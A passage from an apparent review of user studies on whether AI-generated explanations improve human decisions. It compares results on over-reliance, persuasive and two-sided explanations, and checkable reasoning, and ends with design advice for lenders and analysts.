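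Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Participants followed GPT-4o significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase how often participants followed GPT-4o, and they slowed people down. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations based on features or rules often added nothing to predictions alone. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a positive overall effect of explanations, but if the comparison was with unaided people, that effect would also include the benefit of the prediction itself.

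*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, and the researchers chose the questions so that exactly six of its predictions were right.

| What students saw with the question | Followed a right prediction | Gave the right answer despite a wrong prediction | Accuracy |
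|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations did better both when the model's prediction was right and when it was wrong, so following more advice can't alone explain the gain. They were also the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60 percent. The 24-point difference in accuracy is large, but it comes from small groups and only ten questions. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong predictions, so one is probably a copying error.

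The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In a study of 100 students, accuracy was 24.6 percent without help and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with the model's predictions, and no form of extra information made a significant difference. In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent at first, 49.8 percent after they saw the prediction and 48.8 percent after they saw an explanation, though only the explanation made them more confident.

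### Whether the reader can check the reasoning

The results may differ because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it. A student can check each step of the explanation against the question and may notice one that doesn't follow. Nothing in a pupil's file proves that the pupil will pass, so participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues could only judge whether GPT-4o's argument sounded reasonable.

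Narratives of attributions usually have the same problem. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant missed a payment, but not that this applicant will default. The narrative can help the officer catch a wrong decision only if the officer knows something that wasn't in the model's input, for example that the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. The factory heatmaps are different because inspectors can look at the highlighted part.

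The evidence for this account is mixed. Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of logic questions with about 100 people per group and found that explanations did not help. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that study, and these helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. One of the earlier researchers had written a short argument for every incorrect option, in the same tone as the arguments for the correct options. Flaws in such arguments may be harder to notice than flaws in a language model's reasoning, but neither study tested this.

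The visual puzzles don't fit neatly either, because their answers can in principle be worked out from the pictures. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations are hard to match to shapes. They also used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for those explanations, and acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the possible causes. A more direct test would keep the questions and predictions the same and vary only whether the explanation contains steps the reader can check.

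*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied readers who mostly couldn't check the answers they were judging. High-school graduates, 25 in each group, judged a language model's answers to difficult university entrance questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong.

| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
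|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

One-sided arguments made readers accept more answers, both right and wrong, while arguments for and against helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their own results, this share was highest, at 47.3 percent, when readers saw no explanation. The full reasoning text hardly changed how often readers accepted wrong answers. The benefit of showing arguments on both sides is also uncertain, because a fall from 54.2 to 46.9 percent is about as large as the standard error for groups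 of this size.

### Design choices with some support

For readers without training in statistics, a short narrative conveys what a SHAP plot contains better than the plot itself. Data scientists were less keen on narratives for their own use than for a general audience, so it makes sense to give them the table too.

An explanation should be included only if it helps people decide better than the prediction and its confidence alone, which worked just as well in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Even showing the prediction may lead to worse decisions in borderline cases. The fraud analysts' results suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them an uncertain score, though only three analysts took part.

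If readers can't check an answer, it is reasonable to give them arguments for and against it. Bansal and colleagues tried a version of this that explained the alternative answer only when the model was unsure. People then followed the model's uncertain recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. There is no good reason to ask for a persuasive style, because it did not improve accuracy.

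Software should also check for unusual inputs separately from the narrator. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a warning before the narrative, so that fluent prose can't hide the problem. They demonstrated the problem but did not test this remedy.

Before a lender introduces narratives, it should test them on past applications, including some that the model got wrong and some with abnormal inputs. One group of officers would see only the score, and another would see the score and a narrative. If the narrative increases how often officers follow right and wrong recommendations by the same amount, it has not helped them distinguish between the two, even if their overall accuracy has risen.
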